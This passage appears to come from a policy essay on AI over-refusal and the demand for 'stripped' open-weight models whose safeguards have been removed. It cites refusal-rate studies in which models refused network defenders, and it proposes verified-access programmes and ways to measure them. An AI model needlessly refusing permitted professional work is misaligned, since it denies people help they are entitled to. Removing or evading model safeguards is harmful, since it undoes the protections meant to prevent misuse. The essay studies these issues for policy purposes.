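The team used hosted services, some of which may have had filters outside the model. Someone who downloaded Kimi K2.6 might therefore meet fewer refusals than the table shows. If a host's filter caused the refusals, making the weights more permissive would not reduce them for that host's customers.

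Explaining a legitimate purpose doesn't reliably help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 21.8% of requests from network defenders who said they had authorisation. When the researchers removed that statement, the rate fell to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, because the researchers reworded requests that a model had already refused, and some would probably have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, by contrast, claiming to be a researcher made models more compliant. Models can't check such claims, so they may refuse an honest defender or help someone who is lying.

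None of these studies tried to find out whether fewer needless refusals would mean fewer stripped models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) allows a very rough comparison. It tested models told to answer as a member of a particular social group, and found that needless refusals fell in newer Llama and Qwen models but rose in Gemma 2. In Sokhansanj's counts, the shares of stripped models based on Qwen and on Gemma both grew substantially after March 2025. This gives no sign that Qwen's improvement discouraged the people who produce stripped models. But both families were becoming more popular, and many of the later stripped models were based on newer versions than the ones in the refusal tests.

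A fairer test would count stripped versions per 100 ordinary variants of the same model, to adjust for the model's popularity. Suppose a developer cuts needless refusals in a new release and its count falls from 8 to 5, while the count for similar models from other developers falls from 8 to 7. The change would have prevented about 2 stripped versions per 100 variants, provided nothing else about the new release made it less attractive or harder to strip. Downloads of the stripped versions are also worth comparing this way, because having fewer frustrated users could reduce downloads even if the number of versions stayed the same.

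The refusals that matter most for this purpose are probably those involving sexual role-play and storytelling, which seem to account for much more of the demand than professional work does. A developer could allow more adult fiction while still refusing sexual content involving children or real people. Some developers won't want to, for commercial or moral reasons, and their users will still have a reason to look elsewhere.

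### Verified access

A developer may not want to give everyone a less restricted model for security or biology work. It can instead run a verified-access programme, which gives approved applicants a version that refuses less. The developer first checks who applicants are and what they work on, including any claim that they are only testing.

The programme works best when the less restricted version stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. Handing out the weights is much riskier. In February 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. But keeping the model with the developer doesn't help people who chose open weights for privacy, such as a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company.

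The speed of approval also matters. A three-week approval process would have been useless to Hugging Face when it needed help analysing an attack on its own systems. Security teams would need approval before an emergency, and independent researchers would need a way to qualify that doesn't depend on working for a well-known organisation.

Police experience with young hackers is a reason for modest expectations. Bada and colleagues compared people who had attended workshops on lawful uses of their skills with people who had received only a warning letter or a visit. Attendees valued the workshops but did not report significantly less offending afterwards. The survey was very small, though, and could easily have missed a real benefit.

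Verified access might attract more people than workshops do, though mainly professionals, because approved security researchers get the same help that a stripped model would have given them. Workshops require people who enjoy attacking websites to take up a different activity. To assess how well a verified access programme works, developers could publish the number of applications, the share they approve and how long approval takes. They could also ask applicants whether they used a stripped model before and whether they still use one six months later.
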